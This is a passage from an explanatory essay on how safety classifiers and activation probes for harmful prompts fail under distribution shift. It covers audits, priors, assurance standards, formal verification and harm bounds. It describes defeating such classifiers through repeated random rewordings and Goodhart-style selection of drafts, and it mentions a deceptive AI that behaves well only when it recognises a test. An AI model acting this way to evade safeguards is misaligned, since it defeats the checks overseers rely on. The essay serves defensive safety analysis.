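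Adding long prompts to the training data solved the problem but multiplied the cost of training by 22. The rolling window, which scores short stretches of text separately and keeps the highest score, came close without any long examples. This design assumes a labelling rule under which one harmful passage makes the whole prompt harmful, whatever surrounds it. Where developers can defend such an assumption, it can replace coverage. The rolling window did not help with every shift, though. The same probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such attacks.

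### New collections of harmful prompts

Probes can also fail on prompts of ordinary length. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained probes on seven open models, using one collection of harmful questions and one of harmless instructions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same collections. On two other collections that contained only harmful requests, the probes caught between 0% and 43%. One probe had an error of 0.6% on the held-out examples but missed every request in one of the new collections. If the labelling rule was the same, some inputs must have been at least 167 times as common in that collection as in the original data.

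In their next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three of the models labelled between 63% and 92% of the resulting texts as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless texts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Reviewers would have called these texts harmless from the start, so a change in the labelling rule doesn't explain the errors. The training data apparently contained few harmless questions in the form that harmful ones usually take.

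Later tests on more varied data were less alarming. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and tested classifiers on each dataset after training them on the others. Six datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so in an ordinary test, which mixes all the datasets, a classifier can do well just by recognising where a prompt came from. The AUROC was 8 to 16 points higher in ordinary tests than on datasets left out of training.

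The cause of that gap is still uncertain. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, note that the earlier work looked for features that merely identify a dataset and found that these features did not explain the gap. Some of the gap may come from the labels. "Malicious" covers requests for dangerous information in one dataset and attempts to extract a password in another, so leaving out a dataset can change the labelling rule as well as the inputs.

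David and Fomin tested probes on newer models in the same way. On two of the harder collections, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached AUROCs of 80 and 81 out of 100, while several probes on Qwen3.5-9B reached about 95. Adding an instruction to classify the prompt raised the average by up to about 4 points.

These figures look much better than those of Wang and colleagues partly because AUROC does not depend on where the cutoff is set. A probe can rank nearly every harmful prompt above nearly every harmless one and still miss all the harmful ones if every score on the new data falls below the old cutoff. A company has to choose a cutoff before it sees the labels. David and Fomin describe their detection rate at a cutoff that flags 1% of harmless prompts as comparable to the 43% that McKenzie and colleagues reported for probes in 2025.

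### A shift with the labels and coverage intact

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, tested what happens when only the mixture of familiar inputs changes. They used harmful and harmless prompts in two styles, direct requests and requests wrapped in role-play or a hypothetical story. In training, 95% of the harmful prompts were wrapped and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. They then balanced the styles, and finally reversed the pattern. The table compares the accuracy of probes on Gemma-2B with that of a rule based only on style.

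| Mixture in the test | Style alone | Ordinary probe | Probe trained with IRM | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 95% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Balanced | 50% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 86.8% |
| Reversed | 5% | 46.5% | 47.5% | 81.5% |

Judging by its first and last results, the ordinary probe was right on about 97% of prompts that fitted the training pattern and 44% of those that did not. These average 70.5%, almost exactly the accuracy the researchers measured on the balanced mixture. So the error rate within each group stayed the same, and accuracy fell only because the proportions of the two groups changed.

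This is the kind of shift that defenders of covariate shift have in mind, and it still raised the error from 5.5% to 53.5%. No group became more than 19 times as common, so the B-times bound holds, but it is useless because 19 × 5.5% is more than 100%. Importance weighting would have revealed the problem by giving more weight to the examples that break the pattern, which make up about 100 of 2,000 labelled examples from the training mixture. But someone would have had to know to weight by style.

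CARE, the method Karlekar and colleagues propose, learns a single activation direction shared by all styles and a separate correction for each style. The table shows results for the shared direction. It helped a great deal here, but on Qwen2.5-7B its accuracy under the reversed mixture was only 45% or 52%, depending on the layer. CARE also needs training data that records each prompt's style.

The size of a shift poorly predicts how much accuracy will fall. In another of their tests, probes were used to detect toxic statements about different groups of people, and the shift made some groups 13 times as common. The accuracy of an ordinary probe on Ministral-3B fell only from 78.4% to 72.6%.

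Updating the language model can also cause problems for a probe, because the same text can then produce different activations. As with the fault in the music service's records, the labelling rule for the text stays fixed while the rule for the recorded numbers changes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulates such updates by rotating a text's embedding, a list of numbers with a total length of 1, or by adding noise to it. Noise that sounds small can be large, since a typical change of 0.02 in each of 4,096 numbers has a total length of about 1.3, which is more than the embedding itself. Tests with real updates are needed to measure how much worse probes perform in practice.

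### Audits for a particular classifier

The company can test its labelling rule by having its current reviewers relabel a random sample of spring pairs without seeing the old labels. The inputs are identical, so changed inputs cannot explain disagreement. Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so the company also needs some pairs that two reviewers labelled in spring. If those two reviewers' labels differ on 2% of pairs, and the old and new labels differ on 7%, the rule has probably changed. To measure how much the change matters for current traffic, reviewers can label a sample of autumn pairs under both the old policy and the new one. A hospital cannot do this when the label is an outcome, because it cannot observe the same patient twice.

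For changes in recording, the company can store raw conversations and run them through the old and new software. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set from a shifted distribution. It measures

D = Pr[the old and new versions choose different outcomes],

where an outcome might be to answer or to refuse. If D is 3% on the fixed set, the update cannot have raised the classifier's error there by more than three percentage points. The fixed set provides no information about new kinds of request, which is why the fresh one is needed too.

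To look for gaps in coverage, the company can train a second classifier to separate spring from autumn traffic and have reviewers label the pairs with the highest density ratios. Before deployment, it can also exclude whole topics, languages, prompt lengths or model versions from training and test on each. It should report the miss rate separately for each combination of style and label. Good results on these tests apply only to the kinds of input that somebody thought to exclude.

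If the error has already risen, the company can use a labelled autumn sample to divide the rise between changes in inputs and changes in labels. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that many methods for this give no confidence intervals, which matters when labels are scarce. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests which subgroups have lost performance and whether a proposed change in inputs or outcomes explains the loss, without assuming that the proposal is correct. Small groups are a problem for any such test. If a sample of 2,000 autumn pairs contains 40 encoded requests and the classifier errs on 10% of them, the 95% margin is about nine percentage points either way. If no encoded requests occurred in spring, the company has no earlier labels to compare and can measure only the autumn error on these requests.

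## What may a safety argument assume without proof?

The audits just described work after labels arrive, or on kinds of input that somebody thought to test. A company that deploys its classifier before labels arrive relies on assumptions it has not proved, and researchers disagree about which assumptions are acceptable.

As a starting point, Ben-David and colleagues require that an expert can judge the assumption, that it is mathematically precise, and that it yields a guarantee. They describe these requirements as competing, and their theorems test only whether an assumption yields a guarantee.

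The three requirements compete. An experienced reviewer can judge the claim that autumn users ask much the same things as spring users, but that claim has no definite mathematical meaning. The claim that the joint error λ is below 2% is precise and gives a guarantee when the discrepancy is small, but no weapons expert could judge it, because it depends on labels that nobody has. The earlier claim, that at most 0.2% of autumn traffic is more than 50 times as common as it was in spring, comes closer to meeting all three requirements. Someone who reads the traffic can look for counterexamples, and the claim yields a bound if the labelling rule has stayed fixed.

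### Averages instead of worst cases

The requirements don't specify whether a guarantee must hold in every case that an assumption allows. In the impossibility theorems, a learner fails if it has high error under a single labelling, however far-fetched. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that this gives too much weight to hard but rare cases. They put a joint prior, a probability distribution expressing what the learner believes beforehand, on the source inputs, the target inputs and the labelling rule. They keep the covariate shift assumption, so the same rule applies to both domains. They score a learner by its target error averaged over the prior.

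The best possible learner is then easy to describe. It uses the data to update the probability of each labelling rule, and gives each target input its more probable label. Let p(x) be the updated probability that input x has label 1. The lowest achievable expected error is

e* = average over target inputs of the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x).

Dong and colleagues measure the remaining doubt by the posterior target label uncertainty,

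U = average over target inputs of [ −p(x) log₂ p(x) − (1 − p(x)) log₂(1 − p(x)) ].

U is 0 if the prior and the data settle every label, and 1 if every label is a coin toss. With two labels, the expected error e of any learner satisfies

e ≥ U²/4 + e*².

1. The expression in brackets is never more than 2√(p(1 − p)), so U/2 is at most the average of √(p(1 − p)).
2. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so U²/4 is at most the average of p(1 − p).
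3. If m is the smaller of p and 1 − p, then p(1 − p) = m − m². The average of m is e*, so the average of m − m² is at most e* − e*².
4. Hence e* ≥ U²/4 + e*², and no learner's expected error is below e*.

In the safety score example, spring pairs scored either below 0.2 or at least 0.6, and autumn pairs all score in between. Suppose the autumn scores are spread evenly and the prior treats every cutoff from 0.2 to 0.6 as equally likely. A pair scoring 0.3 then has a 75% probability of being dangerous, because that is the probability that the true cutoff is above 0.3. The best learner puts its cutoff at 0.4 and has an expected error of 25%. U is 0.72, so the lower bound is 0.13 + 0.06, or about 19%.

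Dong and colleagues work through the same case with different numbers and show how much partial coverage helps. If spring traffic had included scores up to 0.3 and from 0.5 upwards, the spring labels would reveal the cutoff half the time. The rest of the time, only half the autumn traffic would be in doubt, so the expected error would fall from 25% to about 6%.

A prior can even make a task that looks hopeless easy. In another of their examples, the boundary between the labels always runs through the middle of the target inputs, as if the company knew that the lower-scoring half of each season's traffic was dangerous. The learner can then use source labels to tell which side has label 1, and unlabelled target inputs to find the middle. With unlimited data, the best learner makes no mistakes, even though source and target share no inputs and the discrepancy is 1.

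A safety argument needs a limit that the error is unlikely to exceed, not just an expected error. In the first example, the error of the cutoff at 0.4 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50%, so the limit that holds with 95% probability is 47.5%, hardly better than the worst case of 50%. The formula with U gives only a lower bound, so developers can use it to identify an unsuitable source, as Dong and colleagues suggest, but not to show that a classifier is safe.

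### Who can justify the prior?

Data change the odds between two labelling rules by a simple formula:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under the first rule / probability under the second).

In the impossibility proofs the last factor is 1, so the data don't change the odds. In the example of the twelve alternating points, a developer who starts with even odds between the all-0 rule and the all-1 rule has an expected error of 50%, while one who starts out 99% sure of the all-0 rule has an expected error of 1%. Both have the same data, so the lower expected error comes entirely from the second developer's initial opinion.

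Sampling error is minor by comparison. Dong and colleagues show how to estimate U from unlabelled target inputs. With 100,000 such inputs, the chance of overestimating U by more than 0.01 is about two in a billion. But they concede that practitioners often cannot specify the prior precisely, though they expect that some can, for instance when two related graphical models describe the source and the target.

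A prior could also come from experience. If a hospital group had moved similar models between sites fifty times, the frequency of failures would be a reasonable starting point. A company with a weapons classifier may have seen only four comparable changes in its traffic. Even if the classifier did not fail after any of them, the record would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence. That bound applies to the next change only if it resembles the earlier ones.

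The prior also no longer describes the inputs once somebody chooses them for their effect on the classifier. Suppose a random rewording of a forbidden request has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through. A user who tries 1,000 independent random rewordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works. If the user posts it online, the classifier misses every copy, while its average miss rate over all possible rewordings is still 0.1%.

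Choosing outputs by their safety score can make users more likely to see dangerous ones, even if nobody intends it. Suppose one draft answer in 1,000 is dangerous but gets a better safety score than any harmless draft. If the chat model writes 100 drafts and shows the one with the best score, the user has about a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) relates this sort of failure to Goodhart's law, by which a measurable proxy for harm may match human judgement well in normal situations but stop matching it when a system optimises for the proxy.

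An adversary is still weaker than the opponent in the theorems, because users can choose what to type but not how reviewers would label it. The company could therefore use an average for ordinary users and count every dangerous request from people looking for gaps as missed. This division is sensible for the overall error but helps much less with the miss rate, because the people looking for gaps probably send most of the dangerous requests.

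### What assurance standards require

Safety engineers have always had to accept some unproved assumptions. They usually make the developer write them down, give evidence for them and plan for their failure. AI safety researchers have given similar advice for a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed distributional shift among five practical research problems. Its example was a cleaning robot whose habits from one kind of workplace are dangerous in another. The paper said such a robot should both recognise an unfamiliar setting and behave safely in it.

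Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York for building a safety case, or safety argument. They stress that safety claims hold only in the stated context. Their worked example is a camera system that detects stop signs. Within 80 metres of a sign, it must detect the sign correctly in 95% of video frames, and fewer than 1% of frames may contain a false detection.

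The developers then list the conditions under which performance must hold: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every one that can occur. A tester who used 300 mistake-free tests to show an error below 1% in each combination would need about 518,000 labelled images. In the example, the images came from Germany, so the developers had to remove signs that British roads do not have. Heavy rain was too rare in the data, so they added artificial images of it. These images make up for the missing data only if artificial rain affects the classifier in the same way as real rain.

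Aviation regulators take a similar approach. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, wants evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", along with performance monitoring and controls on how representative the data are. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the description of operating conditions also provides the framework for selecting and collecting the data. EASA has proposed detailed specifications to put such principles into regulation. The AMLAS method has contributed to work on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. One objective of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is that a system should tolerate operational inputs inconsistent with its training inputs.

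Each of these requirements gives the developer a way to argue for a statistical assumption, or to limit the damage if it is false, but none of them removes the need for such an assumption.

| What the developer provides | Assumption it supports or replaces |
|---|---|
| A declared operating domain | The target stays within known limits |
| Data relevant to that domain | The labelling rule and the way of recording inputs stay the same |
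| Data that cover all listed conditions | Coverage is full and the density ratio is not extreme |
| Checks on the labels | Reviewers' labels are close to the truth |
| Separate data for final tests | The measured source error is not too low because of tuning |
| Runtime checks | A harmful shift is visible in the inputs or outputs |
| A fallback | Some other procedure is safe on the inputs the classifier cannot handle |

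These requirements do well on the first of Ben-David and colleagues' three tests, because a driver or pilot can judge whether a list of weather conditions is reasonable, but they do worse on the other two. Paterson and colleagues ask for "sufficient" data and leave the developer to justify what that means, so their method doesn't yield a value for the density-ratio bound B. They acknowledge that how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective remains an open question.

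The company's final tests also deliberately over-represent difficult cases. This is a good way to find faults, but the share of mistakes in such a test doesn't estimate the target error. For that, the company would first have to weight each kind of case by its share of real traffic.

A list of conditions can also leave out the one that matters. Paterson and colleagues mention a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Its use in clinics revealed a hazard that nobody had identified during design: the system could correctly classify a case as cancer and still mark too little of the tissue. Conditions for text are likely to be harder to list than weather conditions. AMLAS is also primarily for conventional classifiers, not large language models.

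The theorems take the target as given, but a company partly decides its declared domain and can enforce it. If it refuses Base64 text and prompts longer than any it has tested, those inputs no longer reach the classifier. The uncovered share τ then shrinks, which brings the coverage assumption closer to being true.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers want proofs instead of such judgements. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every empirical test relies on fairly strong assumptions, for instance that the test inputs are similar enough to those in deployment. They add that developers should assume shift will occur, since powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. In their example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. This suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but other drivers may behave more aggressively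 once they are used to such cars. A deceptive AI system could also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

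The world model can contain a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting what people will do, but the verifier must then check the specification for all of them. In the running example, the proof would have to cover every text a user could type. It would need no coverage, density ratio or prior over inputs, and it would still hold if users' habits changed. But it would need a formal definition of a dangerous answer, which is the same thing as the labelling rule. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar example and admit the difficulty. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

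The main objection is that a proof depends on every unproved premise in its world model. The evidence that the model fits the world comes from past observations, so, like a test result, it can stop being valid after a shift. The problem is worst where the model has to include biology. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can never make anything harmful would require knowing what each sequence does in the body. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as far beyond the state of the art because much human RNA still has no known function. The speaker supports using AI to write formally verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

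Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this and propose to include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

This is honest, but it soon requires a very small ε. With ε at 0.1%, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%. For 99% confidence over the 10 million pairs that the company's chat model handles in a day, ε would have to be about one in a billion. Butler and Finelli found it infeasible to test for that rate, which the world model now has to meet instead of the classifier.

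They also reply that an AI system able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This may be right for a system that acts on its own, but it is a weaker reply to concerns about misuse, because a chat model can give someone a recipe for a weapon without being able to predict what happens next. They add that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is correct, but in saying so they concede the objection's main point. Writing the beliefs down is still useful because an expert can then examine them, as the first of the three requirements demands.

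Safeguarded AI, the largest programme in this area, has since changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it, and Dalrymple was its first director. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, the current director, reports in the May 2026 programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has moved into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

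The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where the premises are easier to defend because a program's code is already a formal object. Ammann cites an American defence project in which formally verified software withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit. The programme also plans to check at runtime whether new observations fit the mathematical model. Ammann adds that anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the actual system they are dealing with.

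*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models among its priorities but notes that they remain hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn a world model that people can verify, and that the agents measure its error and correct it as they go. A false premise could then be noticed sooner, but the measured error describes only situations that the agent has already met.

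### A harm bound worked through

The choice of assumption can change a safety argument's result by a factor of several hundred. Suppose a classifier makes N decisions, each wrong with a probability of at most ε, and a mistake leads to serious harm with a probability of at most c. Then

expected number of serious harms ≤ N × ε × c.

This holds even if the mistakes come in clusters, and the probability of at least one serious harm is never more than the expected number of serious harms. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a limit on how often harms of a given size may occur each year, and a company could compare its result with such a limit.

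The chat model handles 10 million pairs a day, and the spring data do not cover 5% of them. The classifier's mistakes on covered pairs amount to 1% of all traffic, or 100,000 a day. If it does equally well on the uncovered pairs, it makes about 105,000 mistakes a day in total. If the company counts every uncovered pair as a mistake, which gives the top of the interval of width τ, the total is 600,000.

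Most of those mistakes are false alarms, but the serious ones are dangerous answers that get through. Dangerous requests of familiar kinds make up 0.1% of traffic, and the classifier misses 5% of them, or 500 a day. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10 million dangerous answers leads to serious harm.

| Treatment of the 500,000 uncovered pairs a day | Dangerous answers let through per day | Expected serious harms per year |
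|---|---|---|
| Assume they are like the rest | about 530 | 0.02 |
| Count them all as dangerous and missed | up to 500,500 | 18 |
| Send them to reviewers who miss 2% | up to 10,500 | 0.4 |
| The same, but recognise only 90% of them | up to 59,500 | 2.2 |
| Block them all | up to 500 | 0.02 |

The first two rows describe the same classifier and the same data. The harm figure in the first row is about 950 times lower because it relies on the assumption that familiar and unfamiliar traffic are alike, which nothing the company has observed supports. The second row requires no assumption about the uncovered traffic, but few companies could operate with such a result. Blocking lowers the figure again but means refusing up to 500,000 harmless requests a day.

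A fallback replaces the assumption about the classifier's error on uncovered inputs with two others, one of which is that the company can recognise these inputs. A PQ learner could provide a rule for recognising them, but its guarantee holds only if the true labelling rule belongs to a known class. In the fourth row, the 50,000 pairs that the check misses account for most of the harm.

The other assumption is that reviewers miss only 2% of dangerous requests among the pairs they receive. A miss rate measured on familiar spring requests might not hold for these pairs, just as the classifier's error rate might not. But the company can measure the reviewers' miss rate directly on the uncovered traffic. If specialists recheck the reviewers' work and find that they caught all of 150 randomly chosen dangerous requests from that traffic, the zero-failure bound gives a miss rate of at most 2%.

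Adding a second automatic check is cheaper but harder to justify. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two safeguards each fail once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in n² cases. Under that assumption, a second classifier that also misses 5% of dangerous requests would cut the 500 familiar misses a day to 25. But if the company trained both classifiers on the same spring labels, they may well miss the same requests, and the number could stay at 500. The company therefore needs separate evidence of independence, ideally from testing one classifier on requests the other is known to miss.

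The least well-supported number in the calculation is c. It has to hold for the answers that get through, and people who keep trying until they succeed are probably more likely than others to act on what they learn. If c is one in 100,000, every figure in the last column rises a hundredfold, and no data about the classifier would reveal the error.

Unlike blocking, human review also produces labels for the part of the target that the spring data missed. After one week, reviewers would have labelled 3.5 million such pairs. The company could retrain the classifier on some of them and measure its error on a separate random sample of them. It could then send fewer pairs to review for as long as users keep writing in the same way.
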